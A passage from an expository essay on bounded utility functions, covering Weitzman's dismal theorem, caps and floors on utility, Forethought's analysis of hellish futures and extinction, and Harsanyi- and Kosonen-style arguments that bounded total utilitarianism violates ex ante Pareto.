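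In practice, nobody knows the width of the curve, so people must estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability density of a large fall, x, now shrinks only like 1/x^m, where m grows with the number of observations and the strength of prior knowledge. The loss still grows like e^x. Since an exponential eventually outgrows any power, the loss multiplied by its probability density grows without limit, and expected utility is minus infinity. More data would increase m, but no finite amount would change the result.

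The infinity comes from levels of consumption far too low for anyone to survive. If m is 50, the product shrinks as consumption falls, and starts to grow only once consumption is roughly 10^−22 of today's level. The theorem therefore depends on assuming that outcomes keep getting worse as consumption falls, even past the point where everyone would have died.

Weitzman applied the theorem to climate change because extreme warming is hard to rule out. He started from 22 studies that the UN's climate panel cited in 2007 and added a rough allowance for carbon escaping from thawing soils. He estimated that if greenhouse gases doubled, the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C would be about 5 per cent, and the chance of warming above 20 °C about 1 per cent. He called these numbers very crude.

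### Capping the loss with a value of life

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses an asteroid to show the problem with unlimited losses. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and reduce consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with gamma above 1, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite value on avoiding a small risk of their own death.

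Weitzman's model already has a cap of this kind. People die if consumption falls to a level D, and death has a utility of 0. He works out D from the rate, λ, at which people would give up consumption to reduce their risk of death. Studies of individual choices suggest that λ is around 100, so a person would give up about 1 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If gamma is 2, D is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for the end of civilisation. A λ of 1,000 lowers D to 0.1 per cent.

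If gamma is 2, a society that faces a probability q of destruction should be willing to give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove the risk.

| λ | Share worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Share worth paying to remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| No cap | 100% | 100% |

The 83 per cent figure is Weitzman's own example. His estimate of the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next two centuries is roughly one in a million. With a cap, society can spend little on disasters that are unlikely enough. But for the larger risk, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the payment from a third of all consumption to five sixths.

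Weitzman's (2009) defence in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* is that a cap removes the infinity, but willingness to pay still depends heavily on where one puts the cap, and past data can't show where it belongs. This point holds without the infinite result, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form.

A floor on utility does not always remove the infinity either. Formally, the theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today for each unit of a tiny guaranteed addition to future consumption. Square-root utility has a floor at zero consumption, but its slope there is infinite, so this amount can still be infinite. Weitzman's cap avoids this by limiting how low consumption itself can go.

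### Rejecting the fat tail

Another reply is to keep the utility function and question the probabilities. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and his 2010 paper shows why with a simpler version. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a low level c shrinks in proportion to c^a. The expected loss is then infinite only if gamma is at least a + 1. Weitzman gets an infinite loss for every gamma above 1 because his fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the chance of falling below c shrink more slowly than any power of c.

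To estimate a, Nordhaus measured changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. His estimate of a is about 4.2 for all these declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 per cent. The expected loss would therefore be infinite only if gamma were at least 5.2 on the first estimate or 3.4 on the second, but Weitzman uses 2.

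This is good evidence about national disasters, but weaker evidence about a global one. The countries in the data could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The theorem also depends on what happens as consumption approaches zero, which no country has experienced.

Nordhaus also argues that Weitzman overestimates the probability of extreme warming. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives too much weight to the least informative ones if the studies are partly independent. Nordhaus proposes an upper limit of about 12 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. This is an upper limit because past warming also released carbon dioxide, so simply comparing temperature with carbon dioxide levels overstates how much warming the gas causes.

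In reply to the point about averaging, Weitzman said that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not repeated measurements of the same thing. He would still find the chance of warming above 10 °C disturbing if it were 2 per cent instead of 5. He added that a limit on warming would not limit the damage, because nobody knows how much harm such high temperatures would do.

If the tail is thin enough, willingness to pay is finite even without a cap, and considering rarer and rarer disasters eventually makes little difference. Nordhaus compares this to a rule that keeps buildings 100 metres from an earthquake fault. If planners consider the worst earthquake in 1,000 years instead of the worst in 100, the safe distance may hardly change. In a case like the dismal theorem, the safe distance would keep growing as planners considered rarer earthquakes. He also points out that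 Weitzman's model contains no policies. If society cannot prevent the very worst outcomes, they add nothing to a policy's value.

### A term for the rarest events

If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, a sufficiently unlikely disaster cannot change a decision. The economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky considers this a defect. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2000, she treats a prospect as a list of bounded utilities, one for each possible state of the world, and proposes three axioms:

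- The score that ranks prospects is linear and continuous in these utilities.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, whenever it places prospect A above prospect B, there is some positive probability below which no change to an event's outcomes can reverse the order. Ranking by expected utility meets this condition when utility is bounded. If all utilities lie between 0 and M, changing the outcomes in an event with probability ε can change each prospect's expected utility by at most εM. So if A's expected utility exceeds B's by d, no such change can reverse their order when ε is below d/(2M).

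Chichilnisky proved that any ranking that satisfies her axioms uses a score of the form

w × expected utility + (1 − w) × R,

where w is strictly between 0 and 1, and R depends only on what happens in arbitrarily rare events. For example, suppose there is a state for each whole number n, with probability 1/2ⁿ. If a prospect's utilities settle towards some value as n grows, R is that value. A safe policy gives a utility of 1 in every state. A risky policy gives 1.1 in the first 20 states and 0 in all later ones, so its chance of disaster is about one in a million. The risky policy has the higher expected utility, but if w is 0.9, it scores 0.99 and the safe policy scores 1. Moving the start of the disaster from state 21 to state 1,000 would not change the order.

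The added term makes some risks unacceptable however unlikely they are, which violates a continuity condition that Kenneth Arrow had used. It also treats equal risks differently. State 20 is exactly as likely as all later states combined, but if the disaster happens only in state 20, R is 1.1 and the risky policy ranks above the safe one. Two prospects with identical chances of identical outcomes can therefore have different ranks, so the rule also conflicts with stochastic dominance. With finitely many states, R disappears. The axioms also don't determine w, so they don't settle how much a society should pay.

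Lowering the floor is a simpler way to give unlikely disasters more weight. It increases the range of possible utilities, M, and so lowers the probability below which disasters stop mattering. This leaves open how low the floor should be.

### A hell ten times larger

In Weitzman's model, the worst outcome is death, but some lives are worse than no life at all. Forethought describes a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the resources of the whole solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose the world is heading for this future, and someone can build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the hell ten times larger.

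A wonderful society doesn't seem to become ten times better when it is made ten times larger, but a hell seems to become many times worse, and Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that it becomes ten times worse. In that case, a technology that would either end the hell painlessly or make it ten times larger is worth building only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (Forethought states the condition as a chance below 0.1, which is correct for the chance of the larger hell.) Forethought also thinks that making a hell much bigger could always make it twice as bad, which would mean that badness has no lower limit.

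A floor changes these judgements. If the curve for bad futures mirrors the one in the first section, which has a ceiling at 2, then the floor is −2. With Infernotopia at −1, the hell that is ten times larger scores about −1.998, and a 50 per cent chance of a painless end is enough to justify the technology. The chance needed would be almost the same for a hell a trillion times larger. If Infernotopia were already 99 per cent of the way to the floor, a 1 per cent chance of escape would justify risking a hell of any size.

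Near a floor, people seek risk, the opposite of the caution that a ceiling produces. They risk enormous extra suffering for a tiny extra chance of avoiding it. Beckstead and Thomas call this negative timidity, and show that in expected value theory it requires a lower bound on value. The alternative is negative recklessness, preferring many years of suffering for certain to an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more years. They find both attitudes about as counterintuitive as the positive versions, but think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

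Forethought describes a related problem for views that bound good and bad things separately. When a world is already close to the lower limit, further suffering makes it almost no worse, so on these views it could be worthwhile to add a vast amount of suffering for the sake of a few good things.

Most of the formal arguments for a ceiling support a floor equally well. For someone with no floor, a St Petersburg game whose outcomes are years of suffering is worse than every outcome it could lead to, so they would sometimes give something up to avoid free information, as Lin did. Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded below as well as above. Anyone who accepted a ceiling because of these arguments has the same reason to accept a floor, however implausible a floor seems when they think about Infernotopia. Someone who accepted a ceiling only because very large utopias don't seem much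 better than large ones doesn't have that reason.

### If only goodness has a limit

Intuitions about utopias and hells together suggest that utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, which can make human survival worse than extinction in expectation. Let extinction have utility 0 and the upper bound be 1, and suppose survival leads with probability q to the worst possible future, which has utility −K. The expected utility of survival is then at most (1 − q) − qK, which is negative whenever q is above 1/(1 + K).

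Forethought estimates that about 10^22 star systems are within reach. If the ceiling is close to one solar system's utopia, and badness grows in proportion to the number of systems devoted to suffering, K is at least around 10^22. Survival is then worse than extinction if the chance of the worst future is above one in 10^22, which is about the chance of 73 heads in a row with a fair coin. Forethought concludes that, on such a view, promoting human extinction might be among the best things to do, and presents this as a problem for the view rather than as advice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by giving extra weight to worse outcomes.

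Raising the ceiling does little to avoid the conclusion. A ceiling at 1,000 solar-system utopias raises the critical probability only to one in 10^19. A critical probability of 1 per cent would require a ceiling of about 10^20 utopias, which is far too high to rule out the gambles that a bound is supposed to prevent.

The number of star systems matters much more. If civilisation could never leave the solar system, and a hell there were as bad as a utopia is good, K would be about 1, and survival would be worth the risk as long as the probability of hell was below about 50 per cent. However, a hell could be much worse than that, because common-sense utopia has only 100 billion people at a time and a solar system devoted to suffering might contain far more.

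A chance below one in 10^22 would be very hard to defend. Forethought expects that a few future actors may try to maximise the bad, though far fewer than will try to maximise the good. The argument also holds without the worst possible future, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a future as bad as ten billion hellish solar systems would outweigh everything good about survival.

How goods and bads combine also matters. Under bounded total utilitarianism, a future scores below extinction only if its suffering outweighs its happiness. If good and bad things instead have separate scores and only the good score has a ceiling, more than one solar system's worth of hell would make a future worse than extinction, even if the other 10^22 systems were wonderful.

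The premise that badness grows in proportion to size is easier to question. Going from one solar system to 10^22 solar systems takes 22 tenfold increases, and someone may be confident that the first increase makes things ten times worse but have no clear view about the last one. But there is no obvious point at which additional suffering would start to matter less.

The argument also depends on the reachable stars staying empty if humanity goes extinct. If another civilisation would settle them and might create hells there, humanity might be able to reduce that risk by surviving.

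Even if all the premises are true, the result is awkward for someone who accepted a ceiling to stop tiny probabilities of vast payoffs from dominating their decisions, because without a floor, tiny probabilities of vast suffering dominate those decisions instead.

### Choosing the depth of the floor

A floor prevents this, but how well depends on its depth. In the table, the ceiling is at 1, extinction is at 0, and a hell that fills one solar system is at −1. The second column assumes that survival otherwise leads to a future at the ceiling.

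| Floor | Chance of the worst future above which extinction is better than survival | Chance of escape that justifies risking a hell of any size |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | Any chance at all |
| −2 | 33% | 50% |
| −10 | 9% | 90% |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| None, with −10^22 the worst feasible future | One in 10^22 | All but one in 10^22 |

A shallow floor prevents tiny risks of hell from making survival bad, but makes people in a hell reckless about enlarging it. A deep floor has the opposite effects. Someone who wants to avoid both extremes could choose a floor 10 to 1,000 times as far from extinction as the ceiling is, but none of the arguments for a bound supports a particular number. Removing the ceiling as well would make good and bad futures symmetrical again, but would also make people reckless about both.

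The choice also affects decisions about futures that are mostly good. Forethought compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The table uses Forethought's illustrative scores, adds a view with a floor at −10, and treats the near-best future and the dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures.

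| View | Worst feasible future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and equally distant floor | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor ten times as distant | −10 | 0.77 | −0.30 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

All three views with a ceiling favour the cautious option, but they disagree about whether the ambitious one is better than extinction. If the floor is as distant as the ceiling, the ambitious option is good, though slightly worse than the cautious one. If the floor is ten times as distant as the ceiling, a 10 per cent chance of dystopia is enough to make the ambitious option worse than extinction.

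When someone averages the views' scores, their choice of common scale can reverse the order of the two options. Suppose they give equal weight to Forethought's three views (all those in the table except the one with a floor at −10). If the scale makes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same size on every view, the cautious option averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Forethought also considers a scale that makes suffering equally bad on the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view, and the averages become about 167 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

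## Checking the ranking against each person's prospects

Bounded total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome before applying the bounded function, so it weighs risks to the total. But a risky option also gives each person a prospect of their own. Most utilitarians think the overall ranking should agree with these personal prospects when nobody's interests conflict. The usual statement of this idea is ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means we compare the options before anyone knows how they will turn out.

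Bounded total utilitarianism violates ex ante Pareto, and one toss of a fair coin is enough to show it.

### One coin or many

Suppose everyone in a large population can have either a welfare of 1 for certain or a coin toss that gives 2.1 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose also that people are risk-neutral about welfare, so a prospect is as good for someone as its expected welfare. The toss is better for every person because its expected welfare is 1.05. Let overall utility be 1 − e^(−T/L), where T is total welfare, and let T be 2L under the sure option.

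| Option | Expected welfare per person | Total welfare | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of 1 for certain | 1 | 2L | 0.865 |
| One coin for everyone | 1.05 | 0 or 4.2L | 0.493 |
| A separate coin for each person | 1.05 | Almost certainly close to 2.1L | 0.878 |

Each person has the same chances with one shared coin as with separate coins. Yet the bounded function ranks the shared coin far below the sure option, because there is an even chance that everyone ends up with nothing. It ranks separate coins above the sure option if there are at least 23 people, because good and bad luck cancel out across the population and the total is hardly at risk. In a smaller group, the total varies enough that the sure option ranks higher.

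A larger prize could not make the shared toss better than the sure option, because half of the ceiling is only 0.5. Each person would accept up to a 52 per cent risk of getting nothing for the chance to get 2.1 instead of 1, but the bounded function allows a shared risk of only 12 per cent. It therefore penalises risks that people face together, of which extinction is the extreme case.

### Harsanyi's theorem

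In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem that shows why no other choice of curve would avoid the conflict. It has three premises:

- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto.

It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example in which Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The example sets the utility of a coconut to 0 for each person, and the overall utility of both getting coconuts to 0.

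1. Toss a coin that gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives both of them coconuts on tails. The expected overall utility is half that of the outcome "apple and strawberry".
2. Now toss a coin that gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. The expected overall utility is half that of "apple and coconut" plus half that of "coconut and strawberry".
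3. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good. The overall utility of "apple and strawberry" must therefore equal that of "apple and coconut" plus that of "coconut and strawberry".
4. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects matter, so the overall ranking must agree with hers. The overall utility of "apple and coconut" is then Ann's utility for an apple multiplied by some positive weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

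So the overall utility of any outcome is Ann's utility times her weight plus Bob's utility times his.

The theorem adds up utilities, which need not be the same as welfare. If it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, everyone must have the same utility function. If that function is linear in welfare, overall utility is total welfare. If it is concave, the result is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself.

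In both cases, each person contributes a separate term to the sum. A bounded function of the total doesn't have this form, because the amount one person's welfare adds depends on everyone else's welfare. To satisfy step 3 when each prize is worth one unit of welfare, the function would need f(2) = f(1) + f(1), with f(0) = 0. On the curve from the first section, f(1) is 1 and f(2) is only 1.5.

The sum of people's utilities can stay bounded if their ranges get smaller and smaller. For instance, if the first person's utility is between 0 and 1/2, the second's between 0 and 1/4, and so on, the sum never exceeds 1. Kosonen excludes this by requiring the same range for everyone, as any impartial view would.

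### How large the violations are

Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a slightly curved function violates ex ante Pareto only slightly, but the result also limits what a bound can achieve. If a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone never has an overall utility more than ε lower, then overall utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. The converse also holds, so the worst violation is twice the distance from the closest weighted sum.

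In the coin example, totals range from 0 to 4.2L. The straight line that best fits the curve over this range differs from it by up to 0.21, so the worst violation is about 0.43, or 43 per cent of the ceiling. It occurs in the choice between a certain total of 1.45L and a 34.5 per cent chance, shared by everyone, of 4.2L. Each person has the same expected welfare under both options, but the options' utilities are 0.77 and 0.34 respectively.

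If the totals range only from 0 to 0.1L, the worst violation is about 0.001. But the function is almost straight over that range, so it ranks gambles much as an unbounded one would. A bound can't change the ranking of gambles much without also causing large violations of ex ante Pareto.

### When the number of people can change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Extinction and space settlement change who exists, so a defender of the bound might hope that the theorem doesn't apply to these cases.

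In *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003) extend Harsanyi's theorem to cases where different people exist in different states. They apply ex ante Pareto only to prospects in which the same people exist in every possible state, because they think a prospect has no definite value for someone who might never exist. They also assume a critical level of welfare, c, such that adding a person at that level to a state never changes the ranking. Anyone missing from a state can therefore be added to it at level c. Everyone then exists in every state, so the fixed-population result applies. It follows that the overall ranking must match the expected sum, over the people who exist, of welfare minus c. If c is 0, this is expected total welfare.

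Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber reach a similar conclusion in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* without assuming expected utility theory for individuals or for society. Their argument relies mainly on two premises. The first is that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. The second is a weak principle related to ex ante Pareto. It applies only when the people who might not exist are unaffected, and it favours a prospect that gives better chances to those who are certain to exist.

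| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, Ann doesn't exist |
| Second prospect | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, Ann doesn't exist |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first prospect and an even chance of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him on any reasonable view of risk. But the exponential function with L at 5 scores the first prospect higher, at 0.54 against 0.52, because the first prospect gives Bob his higher welfare when Ann is absent, and this raises the value of a bounded function more than it would if she were present.

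### Kosonen's proof

Theorems of this kind show that some conflict must exist. Kosonen constructs the conflicts directly, starting with a person who is risk-neutral about welfare.

Any function that rises but has an upper bound must be concave somewhere. Suppose it is concave around a total welfare of 1. Then there is a loss, δ, and a slightly larger gain, δ + ε, such that the loss lowers overall utility by more than the gain raises it. Now suppose a choice affects only Alice. The safe option gives her a welfare of 1, and the risky one gives her an even chance of 1 + δ + ε or 1 − δ. The risky option has the higher expected welfare, so it is better for Alice, but the safe one has the higher expected overall utility. For example, if the function is 1 − e^(−T) and the risky option gives 1.6 or 0.5, its expected welfare is 1.05, but its expected utility is 0.596, compared with 0.632 for the safe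 option.

An obvious response is that people are not risk-neutral about welfare. Bernoulli's hypothesis says they should be, which implies that a gamble with equal chances of doubling one's welfare and losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this implausible at first sight, but they suggest an indirect defence. The defence is that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and neutrality is the least arbitrary one. If we follow Broome and define amounts of welfare by how they trade off against chances, the hypothesis is true by definition.

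Kosonen's next case doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Suppose Alice is risk-averse in exactly the way the overall function is, so the two rankings agree when she is the only person who exists. With the function 1 − e^(−T), an even chance of 3 or 0.5 is better for her than 1 for certain, since it scores 0.672 against 0.632. Now suppose there are also many other people whom her choice doesn't affect. Their lives are very good in state 1, with a total welfare of 5, and neutral in state 2, with a total welfare of 0.

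| Option | State 1 (50 per cent) | State 2 (50 per cent) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Alice 3, others 5 | Alice 0.5, others 0 | 0.697 |
| Safe | Alice 1, others 5 | Alice 1, others 0 | 0.815 |

The risky option is still better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, but the safe option now ranks higher overall. Alice's possible gain comes in the state where the total is already near the ceiling, so it adds only 0.002 to overall utility. Her possible loss comes in the state where nobody else has any welfare, and it lowers overall utility by 0.239. If she won in state 2 and lost in state 1 instead, the risky option would rank higher, even though every person's prospects would be unchanged.

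Kosonen's general argument covers any other assumption a defender might make about Alice's attitude to risk, provided that overall utility has both a ceiling and a floor. The risky option now gives an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's welfare by δ, where δ is any positive amount, and the safe option leaves her welfare unchanged. The argument depends on two claims.

The first claim is that if the risky option is at least as good overall however much welfare everyone else has, then utility has no ceiling. The proof uses totals of 0, δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on. Let f(0) be 0 and let x be f(δ), which is positive because more welfare is always better. Starting from a total of δ, the risky option leads to 2δ or 0. If it is at least as good as staying at δ, the step from δ to 2δ must add at least as much utility as the step from 0 to δ, which is x. By the same reasoning, the step from 2δ to 3δ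 also adds at least x, and so on. After n steps, utility is at least nx, so it grows without limit.

The second claim is that if the safe option is at least as good overall however much welfare everyone else has, then utility has no lower bound. The proof is the same in the other direction. Each step down must lower utility by at least as much as the one before it, so utility falls without limit.

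One of the two options must be at least as good for Alice as the other. If the risky option is at least as good for her, the ceiling guarantees that the safe option is better overall at some background total. If the safe option is at least as good for her, the floor guarantees that the risky option is better overall at some background total. Both cases violate ex ante Pareto, since the choice affects nobody else.

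Suppose Alice's own utility has a ceiling and a floor, and her life is going badly. She is close to her floor, so she has reason to gamble. But if the world as a whole is going well, overall utility is close to its ceiling, and the bounded view favours caution on her behalf. If Alice is instead happy in a miserable world, the bounded view favours a gamble that is bad for her.

Removing the floor would block the second half of the general argument. It would not affect the case in which the other people's welfare differs between the two states, because that case uses the function 1 − e^(−T), which has no floor.

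### A similar problem without a bound

Total utilitarians who reject a bound also have difficulty with ex ante Pareto. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) compares two games for Ann and Bob in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. In the first game, if heads comes on toss n, each gets welfare 2ⁿ. In the second, one of them, chosen at random, gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ and the other gets 2.

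| Toss on which heads comes | Probability | Total in the first game | Total in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |

In both games, each person has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. If the same chances are equally good for a person, ex ante Pareto implies that the games are equally good overall. But the second game's total is two units higher whenever the coin lands heads, so the second game stochastically dominates the first. A total utilitarian therefore has to give up either ex ante Pareto or stochastic dominance, whether or not overall utility is bounded.

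This example works only if individual lives can get better without limit. Goodsell gives another in which every life has the same welfare and only the number of people varies. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy Saturnians. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ happy Jovians.

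If you choose red, exactly one of the two groups will exist, so there is a 1/2 chance of two people, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. If you choose blue, either both groups will exist or neither will, so there is a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of four people, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. The red button is therefore better by stochastic dominance. But it isn't better for anyone, because each possible Jovian and Saturnian has the same chance of existing under either choice.

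Goodsell concludes that we should reject the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if they give every possible person the same chances. The planetary example does not rule out a version restricted to finitely many possible people, but the game with Ann and Bob shows that this version still conflicts with total utilitarianism if lives can be arbitrarily good.

These results weaken Kosonen's objection, because total utilitarians who respect stochastic dominance can't satisfy ex ante Pareto in every case. But they don't remove it, because expected total welfare conflicts with ex ante Pareto or dominance only when a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes, and a total utilitarian could leave such prospects unranked. A bounded function violates ex ante Pareto even with one coin flip and two possible outcomes.

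### Rejecting ex ante Pareto

Anyone who wants to keep bounded total utilitarianism must reject ex ante Pareto. Many philosophers and economists already reject that principle, but most of their reasons don't support the way a bounded function ranks options.

Mongin (2017) objects to what he calls spurious unanimity, where people prefer the same option for different reasons. Ann may support a dam because she is sure it will bring tourists, and Bob because he is sure it will keep them away. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement is weak evidence that the dam is a good idea. In the coin example, however, everyone agrees on the probabilities and has the same reason for preferring the toss.

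Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. If each person tosses a separate coin, Ann has an even chance of winning, but "the unluckiest person", who may be Ann, is almost certain to lose. Without a rule about which descriptions to use, the ex ante Pareto principle gives inconsistent results. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that rival descriptions are available in almost every policy choice. But when one coin decides for everyone, the choice of description makes no difference, because each person gets 2.1 on heads and 0 on tails however we refer to them. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the case where the bounded function departs furthest from what is better for each person.

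Egalitarians have a different reason to reject ex ante Pareto, which is that they want people to share the same fate. Gustafsson and colleagues discuss an example from the economist Roger Myerson with two options, each settled by a fair coin. In the first, Ann and Bob either both get 1 or both get 0. In the second, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each person's chances are the same in both options, but some egalitarians prefer the first because it never leads to inequality. A bounded function that is concave over these totals favours the second, so the bounded view counts a shared fate against an option.

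Blackorby and colleagues describe a more general reason not to require ex ante Pareto, which is that it concerns people's prospects, while what finally matters is the welfare they actually get. One could require only that the value of an outcome depend on people's welfare in it, and let society have its own attitude to risk. In their words, "social rationality trumps individual rationality". This allows a bounded function, but it equally allows an egalitarian one that favours people sharing the same fate.

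The most direct defence is that ex ante Pareto takes no account of collective ruin. Suppose eight billion people each face a 1 per cent risk of death. If the risks are independent, about 80 million people will die. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone will. Most people would find the second risk much worse, but unbounded total utilitarianism also ranks it as worse, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. The judgement therefore doesn't show that utility is bounded. A fair test must leave out later generations, as the coin example does, and in that example the shared risk is much less obviously worse.

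A bounded function does not always oppose collective ruin, either. Suppose its lower bound mirrors its upper bound, and each person has an even chance of a welfare of −2.1 or 0. The prospect scores −0.493 if one coin toss settles everyone's welfare and about −0.878 if each person has a separate toss. The function therefore ranks an even chance that everyone suffers above near certainty that about half of them do.

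Rejecting ex ante Pareto also removes one of the main arguments for adding up welfare. The LessWrong post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests maximising the expected value of a bounded function of the sum, but asks why someone who does so should still sum welfare instead of combining it in some other way. A defender can answer that Harsanyi had another argument for adding up welfare, which doesn't use probabilities, and that the impossibility theorems about population size don't use them either. Those arguments support the total view of outcomes but don't determine how to rank gambles. The reason for the bound must then come from the problems with recklessness and infinite expectations.

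### Bounding each person's welfare instead

Another response is to bound the utility of each life and add up these utilities, without applying a further function to the total. This satisfies ex ante Pareto, because overall utility is still a sum of individual utilities. It also avoids Goodsell's game with Ann and Bob, which works only if a life's utility has no upper bound.

But the total can still grow with the number of lives, so the view remains reckless. Using a bounded function of the total would fix this, but Kosonen's general argument would then apply again, since it does not depend on whether individual utilities are bounded.

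If there is also a maximum possible number of people, the sum is bounded without any further function. But this bound, like the physical limits on value, is too high to rule out gambles with tiny chances of success.

Averaging the bounded utilities rather than summing them would keep overall utility bounded for any number of people. It would also satisfy ex ante Pareto when the population is fixed, but it would no longer be total utilitarianism. As with variable-value views, adding bad lives could be better than adding good ones. In the example where Ann might not exist, the average is 1 or 7 under the first prospect and 5 or 1 under the second. The expected average is therefore higher under the first (4 against 3), although the second is better for Bob and the same for Ann.

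### Giving up expected utility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes expected utility theory for both individuals and society. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that most of the theorem survives without that theory, even if completeness, continuity and independence all fail for both. One of their premises is that prospects are equally good overall if they give each person the same chances. From this and two other weak premises, they prove that the ranking of prospects for individuals fully determines the overall ranking. Any such overall ranking must treat one shared coin flip and a separate flip for each person as equally good, which a bounded function of the total does not.

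Keeping expected utility for individuals and dropping it only for society doesn't help either. Pietro Cibinel notes that if a policy that is better in every state is always better overall, then, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto still requires society to rank policies by a sum of individual utilities.

A more limited change is to give up continuity, the axiom that rules out unbounded utility once the theory covers St Petersburg games. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives expected total utility for a finite population without continuity. In general, the utilities must then be arrays of numbers instead of single numbers, much like the pairs that represented the aquarium and the park. This gives unbounded total utilitarianism a foundation like Harsanyi's, but the view remains reckless.

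Applying the bounded function after averaging ranks ordinary gambles by expected total welfare and satisfies ex ante Pareto if people are risk-neutral. But it is as reckless as using an unbounded function. Kosonen adds that it violates continuity, because it assigns the function's upper bound to any gamble with a positive chance of a St Petersburg game.

Ignoring small probabilities avoids recklessness, but Kosonen argues that it also violates ex ante Pareto, because a risk that is negligible for each person can be considerable for the population. Suppose a million people can each receive a tiny benefit in exchange for an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, and the rule is to ignore probabilities below one in 100,000. Under the rule, each person's risk is ignored, so the offer is better for everyone. But the chance that at least one person will die is 63 per cent, which the rule does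 not ignore, so the offer is worse overall if the benefits are small enough. Kosonen concludes that ex ante Pareto gives no reason to prefer bounding utility to ignoring small probabilities.

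## Checking whether distant and past events change the ranking

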